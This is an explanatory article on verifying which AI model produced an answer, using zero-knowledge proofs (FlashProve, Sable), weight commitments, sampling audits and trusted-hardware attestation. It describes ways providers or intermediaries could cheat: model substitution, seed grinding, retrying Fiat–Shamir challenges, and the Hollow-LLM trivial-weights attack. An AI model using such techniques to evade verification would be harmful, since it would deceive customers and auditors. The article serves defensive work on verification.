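# Certificates for individual AI answers, and the problem of verifying models that change after deployment

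## What a certificate for one AI answer would state

An inference-time certificate is evidence, attached to a single AI answer, that a stated model produced that answer from a stated input. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. With commercial models, the customer usually sends a prompt through a programming interface (an API), and the provider runs the model on its computers and sends back text. These certificates are part of verifiable computation, a branch of computer science that studies how to check computations someone else ran.

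Today the customer knows what they asked, what text came back, how long it took and what it cost. Nothing in the exchange shows which model wrote the text or whether the provider cut the answer short, as Solberg points out in *Sable* (2026), a paper on a proof system for models with published weights. The model name on the screen is only the provider's claim, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A good answer doesn't prove which model wrote it, since a cheaper model handles many questions just as well.

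### What may differ from the promise

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money at the customer's expense. The provider could run a smaller or older model under the larger model's name. It could also store the model's numbers less precisely. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model takes about a quarter of the memory but loses detail, because each number can have only 16 different values instead of 65,536. Without changing the weights, the provider could use a cheaper system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a customer's request), drop the early turns of a long conversation, or cut the reasoning budget, which is the amount of hidden working a model may write before its visible answer. It could also send a stored reply to a similar earlier request without running a model at all.

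A provider can do any of this for some requests and not for others. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing services by their text alone, addresses the case where a provider sends one request in ten or twenty to a cheaper model, which no single response can reveal. It also documents that honest providers change temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without telling anyone. A departure from expected behaviour is therefore weak evidence of fraud unless the provider had committed to that behaviour in advance.

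How often substitution happens is hard to estimate, and the best evidence concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide access to official models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. In a closer audit of three of these services, some endpoints behaved in ways consistent with serving a different model from the one claimed. This is worrying for the 187 papers, but the sample is small and comes from a grey market, and it doesn't show how often large providers substitute models.

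Deception can involve parties other than the provider and the customer. A routing service between them can deceive the customer about a model it never called. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes the developer Anthropic on that case and on an attacker who tampers with the stream of text as it leaves the server. Such an attacker also deceives the provider, so an honest provider has its own reason to want certificates. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) adds the outside evaluator, who tests one model and cannot confirm that customers receive the same one. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* considers interventions aimed at one demographic group, political party or person, which outsiders would have great trouble noticing. Harm can also be unintentional. *Scaling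 up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022), an early work on certifying image classifiers, lists buggy serving code alongside dishonest providers.

### The statement

The claim to certify fits into one line:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the output text, W the weights (the numbers that training produced, billions of them in a large model), x the input and r a random seed. F is the procedure that produces y from W, x and r. It runs the input tokens (words or pieces of words) through the weights to score every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. F appends that token to the input and repeats the process until a stopping rule ends the reply.

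Kang and colleagues could leave the seed out of y = f(x; w) because they worked on image classifiers, which draw nothing at random. The seed matters for text because it helps decide which token is selected. Suppose three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A number from 0 to 9, computed from the seed r, selects the most likely token if it is 0 to 4, the next if it is 5 to 7, and the last if it is 8 or 9. Whoever chooses r can influence the answer. A provider could run the model under a thousand seeds, keep the reply it preferred, and truthfully certify that the model had produced it. Solberg therefore requires the seed to be computed from the prompt, the decoding settings, the identity of the weights and a nonce, a fresh random number that the customer supplies. A provider can still refuse to answer until it receives a nonce that suits it, but the customer can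 guard against this by counting refusals.

Even so, W, x and r do not determine the text. Two services with identical weights and different system prompts are different products for most purposes. The fuller statement is

y = F(W, c, x, r)

where c is the configuration, meaning everything besides the weights that shapes an answer. The table follows Song's account of what a provider should commit to, with adapters added.

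| Part of the configuration | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Number format | How many bits hold each weight and each intermediate value, and how to read them |
| Computation graph | Which layers and operations run, and in what order |
| Tokenizer and preprocessing | How text becomes tokens and how images become numbers |
| Templates and hidden insertions | The system prompt, tool descriptions and the markers around a request |
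| Sampling rule and key | The temperature (how readily a draw departs from the top-scoring token), any cut-off for unlikely tokens, and the source of randomness |
| Output constraints | Which tokens are allowed when the customer asks for a fixed format |
| Stopping rule | Which tokens or strings end a reply, and the maximum length |
| Reasoning budget | How much hidden working may precede the visible answer |
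| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that fine-tune a fixed base model |

The certificate needs the stopping rule because otherwise the beginning of any valid reply would also count as a valid reply, and a provider could certify half an answer. It also needs a fresh nonce from the customer, or the provider could resend an old reply with its old certificate. Solberg regards such a replay as harmless when the temperature is zero, because the model then always picks the top-scoring token and a new run would give the same text. At any higher temperature, the customer has paid for a new sample and should get one.

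The system prompt is harder to certify. In Solberg's scheme the customer must see the whole input, including hidden instructions, and rejects a certificate for any other input. Few commercial providers would agree to reveal those instructions. Song's scheme lets the provider commit to the prompt while keeping it secret, so the customer learns that the instructions are the same as yesterday's but not what they say. A certificate can also show that the provider did not lower the reasoning budget, but if the model writes a shorter chain of reasoning under the agreed settings, Song's scheme still counts the run as correct.

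Grace Kind divides the promise differently, into four guarantees: the input, settings and model are the ones the customer sent or requested, and the output is the one the model generated. The output guarantee is easy to forget, but even if the right model runs on the right input, someone could alter the text before it reaches the customer.

### Fixing the weights without publishing them

A certificate has to refer to W, but W contains billions of numbers, too many to send with every answer. The usual solution is to include a hash of W instead. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical method for finding two inputs with the same value.

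Suppose a model has four weights: 3, 8, 1 and 6. A toy hash of two numbers multiplies the left one by 37 and the right one by 59, adds the results, adds 5, and keeps the last three digits. The pair 3 and 8 gives 588, and the pair 1 and 6 gives 396. Hashing 588 with 396 gives 125. This arrangement of hashes over hashes is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and the value at the top, here 125, is its root.

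The provider publishes the root, 125. If it later changes the third weight from 1 to 2, the right-hand pair gives 433 instead of 396, and the root becomes 308. Anyone who noted the old root can see that the model has changed, though the root alone does not show which weight changed or by how much.

The provider can also use the tree to prove the value of a single weight. To show that the third weight is 1, the provider reveals that weight, its neighbour 6 and the value 588. The verifier hashes 1 with 6, hashes 588 with the result, and checks that this gives 125. The verifier doesn't need the rest of the model. Since each level of the tree halves the number of values, checking one of 34 billion weights takes only 35 such steps. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a root of this kind over all the layers of a model and requires the proof for each layer to open its own part of the tree.

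A commitment is a published value that binds the provider to one exact set of weights. The toy version binds poorly because it has only a thousand possible roots, so a cheating provider could soon find four other weights that also give 125. Real hash functions have around 2^256 possible values, which makes such a search infeasible. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for example, the client holds a commitment but none of the model's parameters when it checks answers.

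A commitment can be binding without keeping the weights secret. If each toy weight is a single digit, an outsider can try all 10,000 combinations and keep the 19 that yield 125. Nobody can do this for billions of unknown weights, but someone who suspects that a "proprietary" model is an exact copy of a public one can easily check by hashing the public one and comparing. A hiding commitment prevents this by mixing in a salt, a long random number that the provider keeps secret. System prompts need the salt even more because they are short and sometimes guessable. For a model with open weights, an unsalted root is better because anyone can recompute it from the published files.

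The commitment also has to come from a trustworthy source. A provider that published the root of its small model under the name of its large one could keep issuing valid certificates for the small model. Solberg requires the customer to take the commitment from a public registry, never from the server that answers. The registry is easy to check when the weights are open, but with closed weights somebody has to connect the root to something the customer cares about, such as the model an evaluator examined. Hashing alone cannot do that.

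### Soundness, completeness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers judge a scheme for proving statements by three properties, which Kang and colleagues set out for the case of a model's predictions.

Soundness means that a cheating provider has only a tiny chance, bounded in advance by the designers, of getting a false statement past the check. Song claims a bound of 2^-40, about one in a trillion, over the whole life of a service and against a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts. But at Song's default settings, the statement being proved allows faults in just under half of the computation, measured by compute, so a provider could skip that much on every reply and still pass. A stricter threshold is available, but proving then takes more compute.

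Completeness means that an honest provider's certificate passes. It matters because a customer who sees a failed check cannot tell an honest accident from a fraud. Song's target is at most one failure in about a million responses, including responses to prompts deliberately written to cause trouble.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. For a closed model, the secrets include the weights, the number and width of the layers, the hidden prompts and the hidden reasoning. Even a proof's size or arrival time could leak information, so Song requires that neither depend on any secret. An open model has fewer secrets to protect, and Solberg's system is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight of the model.

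These terms come from the study of proofs, but the two errors they describe, accepting a cheating provider and accusing an honest one, can occur with any kind of certificate.

### Why the same request can give two answers

The equation above treats F as a function, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. This is not quite true on ordinary AI hardware. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with limited significant digits, and round after each operation.

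Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and −100. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, the exact result is 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding −100 leaves 0. If it starts with 100 − 100, it gets 0, and adding 0.4 leaves 0.4. Neither run contains a mistake, and the results differ only because the numbers were added in a different order.

A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and the order in which it combines the pieces depends on the program, the chip and how many other customers' requests it is handling at the time. Researchers call the resulting variation floating-point nondeterminism. The differences are typically far smaller than in the example and usually change nothing a reader could see. But if the sum were one token's score and a rival token scored 0.2, the order of addition would determine which token scored higher.

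The two runs diverge from that point because the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, including its own output. A single changed token therefore changes the input to every later step. The replies may stay close in meaning or reach different conclusions, but a word-by-word comparison would fail either way, even though both came from the same weights and prompt.

The usual way to make such a computation provable is to rewrite the model in exact whole-number arithmetic, which widens the gap. Ticong reports a test from the documentation of FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving which model wrote a reply. Conventional floating-point software generated 192 replies, and each differed at one or more positions from the token that the integer model scored highest. Rounding order is only part of the cause, since the integer model is a somewhat different model. Still, a certificate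 must either name the exact arithmetic that ran or allow a margin for rounding, and a margin wide enough for ordinary rounding error may also allow some cheating.

### Execution, property and truth

People use the word "verified" for at least three different claims about an answer.

One claim is that this model ran, meaning that y = F(W, c, x, r) holds for the committed weights and configuration. This is a claim of execution about a single past run.

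A certificate could also state that the output or the model has some property. A robustness certificate, for instance, guarantees that a classifier would give the same label for every input within a small distance of x. Showing that the model ran on x does not establish this, because the guarantee covers a vast number of inputs that nobody ran. The property can also be a test result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol for certifying how a committed model performs on an evaluation that an auditor has chosen, and Kang and colleagues build a similar protocol for accuracy. Such results can be built from proofs of execution, but they still depend on which questions the auditor asked.

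A certificate cannot establish the last claim, that the answer is true. If a model replies that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a certificate can show beyond reasonable doubt that this model gave this reply, even though the capital is Canberra. Song also excludes the truth of search results and other tool outputs from what the scheme protects, so a model run faithfully on a false web page can give a false answer with a valid certificate. A missing certificate doesn't count against an answer's truth either, since a substituted model can be right.

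A certificate of execution supports only the claim that the model ran. Its value lies in connecting that run to other information about the model. FAR.AI's page for its *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the case that matters most to auditors, in which outside experts have evaluated a model and a user would like to know whether the model now running is that one or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

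### Four views on the evidence

Researchers disagree about what such evidence should rest on. Some want each answer to come with a cryptographic proof that anyone could check without the weights and without trusting the provider or the chipmaker. Others would rely on trusted hardware, where a key built into a chip signs a statement about the software that the machine loaded. A third group prefers recomputation, in which someone with a trusted copy of the model reruns a sample of the requests and compares the results. A fourth would test the service from outside by sending it many prompts and judging from the replies whether the named model probably wrote them.

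## The case for a cryptographic proof of each answer

A cryptographic proof of an answer is a file that the provider computes from the model's run and that anyone can check with a short program. Checking it requires only the file, the request, the reply and the commitment to the weights. Solberg argues that this is the only kind of evidence that relies on cryptographic assumptions alone and that anyone can check at any later time without the weights.

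Suppose a software company announces in March that a named security model has reviewed its code, and a customer asks for evidence in November. By then the provider may have retired the model or gone out of business, but the customer can still verify a proof from March on their own computer. Other evidence would leave the customer depending on someone else. Song objects that a receipt signed by the provider is a statement from the party under suspicion. With attestation, the customer has to trust the chipmaker's keys and firmware instead. To rerun the request, the customer would need the weights, the full context and the sampling seed, which the customer of a closed model never has.

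Regulators could use the same property. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* describes a regulator that requires companies to prove they serve only approved models, without the regulator seeing the weights or hardware. Providers also have reason to want proofs, to protect against tampering, and *AViD Workshop 2026* cites Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype.

Some trust remains. The customer relies on the hash function, on the registry that holds the commitment and on the checking program.

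### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

Proof systems work on exact equations, so their designers first replace the network with an integer model. In Sable, Solberg's system, every weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, scaled by a power of two.

With weights of 0.75 and −0.30 and inputs of 1.5 and 0.8, multiplying each weight by its input and adding gives 0.885. In units of 1/64, the weights round to 48 and −19. In units of 1/32, the inputs round to 48 and 26. The integer sum is 48 × 48 − 19 × 26 = 1,810, in units of 1/2,048, which is 0.884. The rounding loses a little precision, but the chip can now add the terms in any order and get the same integer.

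The next layer needs small numbers again, so the model divides 1,810 by 64 and rounds 28.28 to 28. An equation can state that rounding exactly:

1,810 + 32 = 64 × 28 + 50

The last term, the remainder, must lie between 0 and 63. Replacing 28 with 27 or 29 pushes the remainder outside that range, so the provider cannot choose a different result. Solberg writes the rounding steps in Sable as relations of this kind.

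Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime p, so counting starts again at zero after p − 1, and a false result can satisfy the equation. If p were 101, a provider could claim 4 for a sum that was really 105. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, so its designers had to show that the true numbers at every step stay too small to wrap around.

### Committing to the weights and to the run

The provider commits to the integer weights once, before it serves any request. A plain Merkle tree would let the provider prove one weight at a time, but a proof has to cover billions of them. The provider therefore extends the list of weights with an error-correcting code before hashing it.

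Two weights, 3 and 8, define the line 3 + 8X, which takes the values 3, 11, 19 and 27 at X = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Any other pair of weights defines a different line, which can meet this one at most at one of those four points. A check at one random point therefore detects a false pair at least three times in four, however small the change. Sable does this with columns of about eight million values. It stretches each column to twice its length and opens it at 153 random places in every proof.

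Those openings are also why Sable leaks weights. Each one reveals true points on the curve, and someone who collects enough of these points from different proofs can solve for the weights. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, mixes random values into its commitment to prevent this, but according to Solberg, one such commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. The provider must also make a new commitment whenever the weights change.

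A provider's commitment to a model's weights is not evidence that the model is good. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zero or otherwise trivial and so avoids most of the computation a model of that size should need.

For each request, the provider then runs the integer model and records every intermediate number, including layer inputs, sums, attention shares and rounding remainders. Because the reply already exists, the model can process the prompt and reply in one pass instead of generating the reply again word by word. The proof covers the choice of the next token at each position of the reply. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens and a model of 32 billion parameters, Sable's record holds about 83 billion numbers. At 16,384 tokens it holds about 600 billion, more than fits in the machine's memory, so the program works through the model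 layer by layer and recomputes what it cannot keep.

The provider commits to this record before it learns where the random checks will fall.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying matrices. Suppose the provider claims that C = AB, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier could multiply A by B again, but a test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s takes less computation. The verifier picks a random vector v and compares Cv with A(Bv).

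Let v be (2, 3). Then B·v = (28, 38), and A(B·v) = (104, 236). C·v is also (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, C·v would have been (104, 239), and the claim would have failed.

The verifier must choose v after the provider has fixed C. A provider that knew v in advance could replace the second row of C with (46, 48), which is wrong but still gives 46 × 2 + 48 × 3 = 236. If each entry of v is chosen at random from p values, a false C passes the check with a probability of at most 1 in p.

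For matrices this small, the test takes twelve multiplications, more than the eight needed for the full product. But for square matrices with n rows, the test takes 3n² multiplications and the full product takes n³. At 5,120 rows, the width of Sable's main test model, the full product takes about 1,700 times as many multiplications as the test.

Freivalds' test still requires the verifier to hold all three matrices, and the customer of a closed model has none of them. The sumcheck protocol removes that requirement by extending each matrix beyond its original entries, checking the product at a random position in the extended matrices, and reducing that check to one value from each extended matrix.

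We number the rows and columns 0 and 1 and extend each matrix linearly. Row 2 of A is (5, 6), because each step down adds (2, 2). Column 3 of B is (8, 10), because each step to the right adds (1, 1). Extending C gives 100 at row 2, column 3. If C = AB, this entry must equal 5 × 8 + 6 × 10, which is 100.

The provider now has to justify the 100 without sending the row or the column. At position k, the row of A has the value 5 + k and the column of B has the value 8 + 2k. The provider multiplies the two expressions and sends the result:

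g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then draws a random position, say k = 4, and computes g(4) = 144. Finally, it confirms that the two values at position 4, which are 9 and 16, multiply to 144.

If the provider had claimed 101, it would have needed a different expression whose first two values add up to 101, such as 40 + 19k + 2k². That expression gives 148 at position 4, which doesn't match the true value. Sable draws the position to check from about 2^124 possibilities. Two different quadratic expressions agree at no more than two positions, so the false claim would pass only if the verifier happened to draw one of those.

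For a larger matrix, the provider and verifier write the position in binary and process one digit per round, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. At the end, the provider supplies the value from the weight matrix by opening its commitment. The other matrix is the output of the previous layer, so the verifier checks its claimed value there. The checks continue backwards through the network until they reach the request, which the verifier already has.

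### Table look-ups for everything else

Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to one, uses exponentials. These are hard to express in equations made of sums and products, so designers put the exponential values in a public table.

For two scores of 3 and 1, the model subtracts each from the highest score, which gives 0 and 2. The table lists 1,024·e^(−x), rounded to whole numbers, which is 1,024 for 0 and 139 for 2. These add up to 1,163, so the scores receive 88 and 12 per cent of the total.

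The provider must now prove that every pair of input and output it used appears in the table. Sable uses a technique called LogUp, which turns membership into a sum of fractions. Suppose the provider read entry 2 once and entry 5 twice, and committed to those counts. The verifier draws a random number Z, say 10, and compares two sums:

1/(10 − 2) + 1/(10 − 5) + 1/(10 − 5) = 1/(10 − 2) + 2/(10 − 5)

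Both sides equal 0.525. If the provider had included a 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain the term 1/(Z − 7), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except at a small share of the possible values of Z. The same test works for a pair of numbers after the verifier combines them into one using a random multiplier. It also works for the rounding remainders, because checking that a remainder is between 0 and 63 is the same as checking that it appears in a table of those 64 values.

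Arithmetic modulo p also causes a problem when there are many look-ups. If a false entry occurs exactly p times, its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the check misses it. A proof for 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion look-ups, hundreds of times more than p. Solberg therefore splits them into chunks of at most 2^30 (about a billion) and checks each chunk against its own counts.

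### Removing the conversation

So far the verifier has had to be present to choose v, k and Z. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider instead hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. If the provider alters C to suit a known v, the hash changes and so does v. The provider can therefore produce the whole proof alone, as a file that any number of people can check later.

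A cheating provider can still make small changes and try again, so the chance of success per attempt has to be very small. Solberg puts the corresponding error for Sable at 2^-103. That figure includes the effect of a built-in puzzle that requires about a billion hash computations per attempt. A proof for 4,096 tokens uses around 506,000 challenges.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies the same method to a version of the DeepSeek model. Its framework uses recursion, in which one proof shows that other proofs are correct, to keep the final file at a constant size. It also needs no trusted setup, meaning no secret starting values whose holder could forge proofs. Sable's developers plan a recursive layer but have built only parts of it.

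### How far the cost has fallen

Early systems handled small models slowly. According to Song's summary, ZKML, a 2024 system, took 3,652 seconds on 128 processor threads to prove a run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The same year, zkLLM proved runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Its largest run took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one A100 graphics processor.

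Progress since then is hard to judge from headline proving times. zkGPT (2025) reports proving GPT-2 in about 22 seconds but does not state the number of tokens. DeepProve, a 2026 system, proves 1,855 tokens per minute when several machines share the work, and its proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check.

Solberg compares the systems more fairly by dividing proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. By this measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second and Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 on its main model, which is 40 to 64 times less. FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only the parameters its model uses for each token. Some of the improvement comes from newer chips, since Sable's has 3.5 times as many processing cores as the A100. zkLLM also does extra work to hide the weights, which Sable skips. Even so, a large part of the gain must come from better methods.

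### FlashProve and Sable

Anthropic's security research group built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) and Dixon's *What Is FlashProve?* (2026) give the release date as 2 November 2026, while Playtech's *Anthropic dezvoltă FlashProve* (2026) gives 3 November. The company MoonMath.ai released Sable in the same month.

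The table combines Anthropic's measurements of FlashProve, mostly as Help Net Security relays them, with those Solberg reports for Sable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32.5 billion parameters, all in use |
| Hardware | One H100 and 24 processor cores | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Length per request | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens; 16,384 in the longest test |
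| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |
| What a proof covers by default | One token, the model's top choice after the given text | The whole reply, including sampling and the stopping rule |
| Secrecy | Hides the weights but not the architecture | None |
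| Reported overhead | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |

FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and that commitment then serves roughly 16 million requests. A client downloads 6.5 MB for the commitment and then one proof per request.

The row on coverage matters more than the speeds. By default, a FlashProve proof takes up to 1,024 tokens of text and establishes which next token the integer model would rank first. The 110 tokens per second include all the text the model reads, most of which is context. In the benchmark, FlashProve processed 24 such texts together in 223 seconds. Under the default policy, that run certifies 24 tokens of output, and the customer waits nearly four minutes for the proof.

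FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. Neither policy checks random sampling. If someone cuts a reply short, the shortened version also passes. This account comes from Solberg, who works on a competing system, but Infobae independently lists deterministic decoding among the limits in Anthropic's technical report. Song adds that FlashProve does not support hidden prompts, hidden reasoning or conversations with encrypted history, which most commercial assistants would need.

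Sable covers more of the reply but protects none of the provider's secrets. It suits an auditor who is checking an open model and can handle a 135 MiB file. One proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 adds almost nothing to the proving time, so FlashProve's omission of sampling doesn't seem to mean that sampling is slow to prove in general.

A commercial provider would want Sable's coverage with FlashProve's secrecy, but nobody has yet measured the computational overhead of combining them on a large model.

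The promise that anyone can check a proof also depends on the checking program being correct. The FlashProve team wrote one verifier in C++ for daily use and another in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and the two programs agreed on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic still warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so a person has to compare them. Sable has no machine-checked proof. Its developers corrupted each message of a small proof in turn and confirmed that the verifier rejected every corrupted version. This testing is useful, but it cannot rule out a forgery that nobody has thought of.

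### Why the overhead figures do not compare

It is tempting to conclude from the table that Sable costs about half as much as FlashProve. The two teams divided by different things.

Anthropic compared proving time per GPU with the time that vLLM, a widely used serving program, takes to process the same text on eight H100s in an efficient 8-bit format. The figure of 94 comes from the heaviest load. Solberg compared Sable with a purpose-built engine that serves the integer model. Sable's overhead is 50 times against that engine and about 90 times against a standard 8-bit server.

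The choice of baseline affects the overhead even within one system. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, Sable's reported overhead is just 17 times the inference. This figure is low because the serving engine generates text slowly with that model. If the comparison covers only the reading of the prompt, the overhead of the same proof is 41 times the inference.

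The length of the reply has an even larger effect. Sable's tests used 4,096 tokens, of which the model generated only 16. Models process input much faster than they generate output, while the time needed to prove an exchange depends almost entirely on its total length. Solberg measured 37.4 milliseconds per token for a single user, so a 2,048-token reply takes about 77 seconds to generate. If the whole exchange is 4,096 tokens, proving it would take only slightly longer than the exchange itself. Serving 32 users together cuts the GPU time per reply to about five seconds, which raises the overhead back to between 15 and 20 times.

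A single multiplier is a poor basis for ranking these systems. Comparing proving times on the same hardware, for the same model and the same mix of prompt and reply, would be more informative, but no such comparison exists yet.

### The objection of cost

Proving an answer takes 72 times as much GPU time as serving it, so a provider that proved every answer would need about 72 additional GPUs for each one it now uses. Longer sequences make the problem worse because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable takes 1.57 times as long to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens as four sequences of 4,096, although the total number of tokens is the same. In a test with 32,000 tokens, it ran out of GPU memory. Proving every answer is not feasible today for a popular assistant with long conversations.

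Supporters reply that a provider need not prove every answer. It could commit to each answer when it sends it and learn only afterwards which ones it has to prove. Suppose it cheats on one answer in ten and an auditor demands proofs for one in a hundred. Each answer then has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, and the chance of catching the provider reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 answers and 99 per cent after 5,000. If proving an answer takes 72 times as much computing as producing it, those audits add 72 per cent to the provider's computing bill. Auditing one answer in a thousand would add about 7 per cent, but the auditor would need ten times as many answers to have the same chance of catching the provider.

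*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for such audits, reports that serving throughput falls by less than 1 per cent. Song also proves at most 1 per cent of responses, because a full proof in that design takes about 103 times as long as the inference.

This works well for catching a provider that cheats habitually, but less well for the individual customer, whose own reply will probably have no proof. Requiring the provider to prove any past answer on request, perhaps for a fee, would solve that problem. A few cents is a reasonable price for evidence about a security review, though not for every message in a chat. The objection is therefore strong against certifying every answer, but much weaker against certifying only the answers that people are likely to dispute.

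Proving only part of each run also reduces the computation needed. *Seal, then Sample*, a 2026 system that Song discusses, proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model in 1,259 seconds. When so few blocks are tested, the Fiat–Shamir method is unsafe because a provider can retry until the hash selects blocks that it computed honestly. This search takes only 12.5 milliseconds. The system therefore needs random challenges from an outside source, which reduces the independence that made proofs attractive.

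Accepting weaker guarantees can also make verification faster. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on methods that let several parties compute on data none of them can read. One of its protocols ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system on a single pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, its protocols do not match the guarantees of a zero-knowledge proof.

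Proofs may also keep getting faster. According to Anthropic, as reported by Infobae, an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the model that FlashProve handles at 110 tokens per second. ENTER.CO reports that Anthropic credits its own model, Claude, with finding the improvements. If that is right, further gains could come quickly, but this is the company's account of its own product.

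### How ready the technology is

A review in September 2026 found no product among the four vendors it studied. The systems that followed in November have moved proofs from small demonstrations to models of commercial size, but none has become a service that customers can buy from a large AI provider. Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype. It handles only mixture-of-experts models, and the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Infobae reports that the team left this risk out of scope for this version. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, found no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

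noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* covers the launch of Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model from FlashProve's. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders cannot reproduce those speeds. FlashProve and Sable are open to inspection, and an auditor with a suitable GPU and an open model could try either now.

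## The case for attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation gives evidence about the machine that ran a model instead of proving the run itself. The provider puts the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner. The chip uses a built-in key to sign a report on the software loaded there. A customer who trusts the chipmaker and knows what that software does can conclude that the answers come from the stated model.

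The main attraction of attestation is that the model runs unchanged, with its usual floating-point arithmetic, sampling and hidden prompts. FlashProve and Sable need an integer version of the model. In most recent tests, attestation reduced throughput by less than 20 per cent, and several companies already sell the service.

### From the chip's key to the first request

Attestation starts in the factory, where the chipmaker gives each chip a private signing key and certifies the matching public key. NVIDIA documents that it installs the key in its network switches before delivery, keeps the private half inside a security chip, and uses a series of certificates to connect the key to a root certificate that it manages. Anyone who trusts the root certificate can recognise a signature from a genuine device.

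When the machine starts, it loads the firmware, then the operating system, then the program that serves the model. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and a register in the security chip combines the hashes. Software can add a value to this register but cannot overwrite it.

Suppose the register starts at 0, the three stages have the hashes 214, 530 and 871, and we combine them with the toy hash from the Merkle tree example. Combining 0 with 214 gives 631, combining 631 with 530 gives 622, and combining 622 with 871 gives 408. If someone modifies the operating system so that its hash becomes 531, the register ends at 591 instead of 408. The modified system cannot hide the change, because its hash entered the register before it started running.

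The customer now sends a nonce, and the chip returns a signed report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the report as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The nonce prevents the provider from resending an old report. A machine with a GPU needs a second report, because the GPU has its own firmware and its own key. According to a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver gets signed measurements from a small processor on the GPU, and the verifier then checks the GPU's certificate, the signature and the measured values.

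A value such as 408 is meaningless unless the verifier can match it to the software that produces it. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes the expected values for each release. The IETF, an internet standards body, documents a public service for looking up the expected values for NVIDIA's GPUs. For machines that combine an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU, Intel describes two verifiers, one run by each company.

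The provider's own serving program needs a reference value too. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes reproducible builds as one solution. Any party can compile the shared source code and check that the result matches the program in use.

The customer's request also has to go to the machine that signed the report. Otherwise the provider could use one compliant machine to sign reports and send the requests to a cheaper one. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the signed report contains a public key. The customer encrypts the request with this key so that only the attested machine can read it.

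### Bringing the weights into the report

Boot measurements alone don't cover the weights, because the server reads them from disk after the machine has started. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells attested inference, solves this by including a commitment to the weights, and the code that enforces it, in the measured software.

Tinfoil divides the model's files into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. Each block needs a 32-byte hash, so the tree adds about 0.8 per cent to the storage. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, but four levels connect any block to the root because each node combines 128 hashes instead of two. Preparing Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took a little over 13 minutes, and Tinfoil has to do this only once per model.

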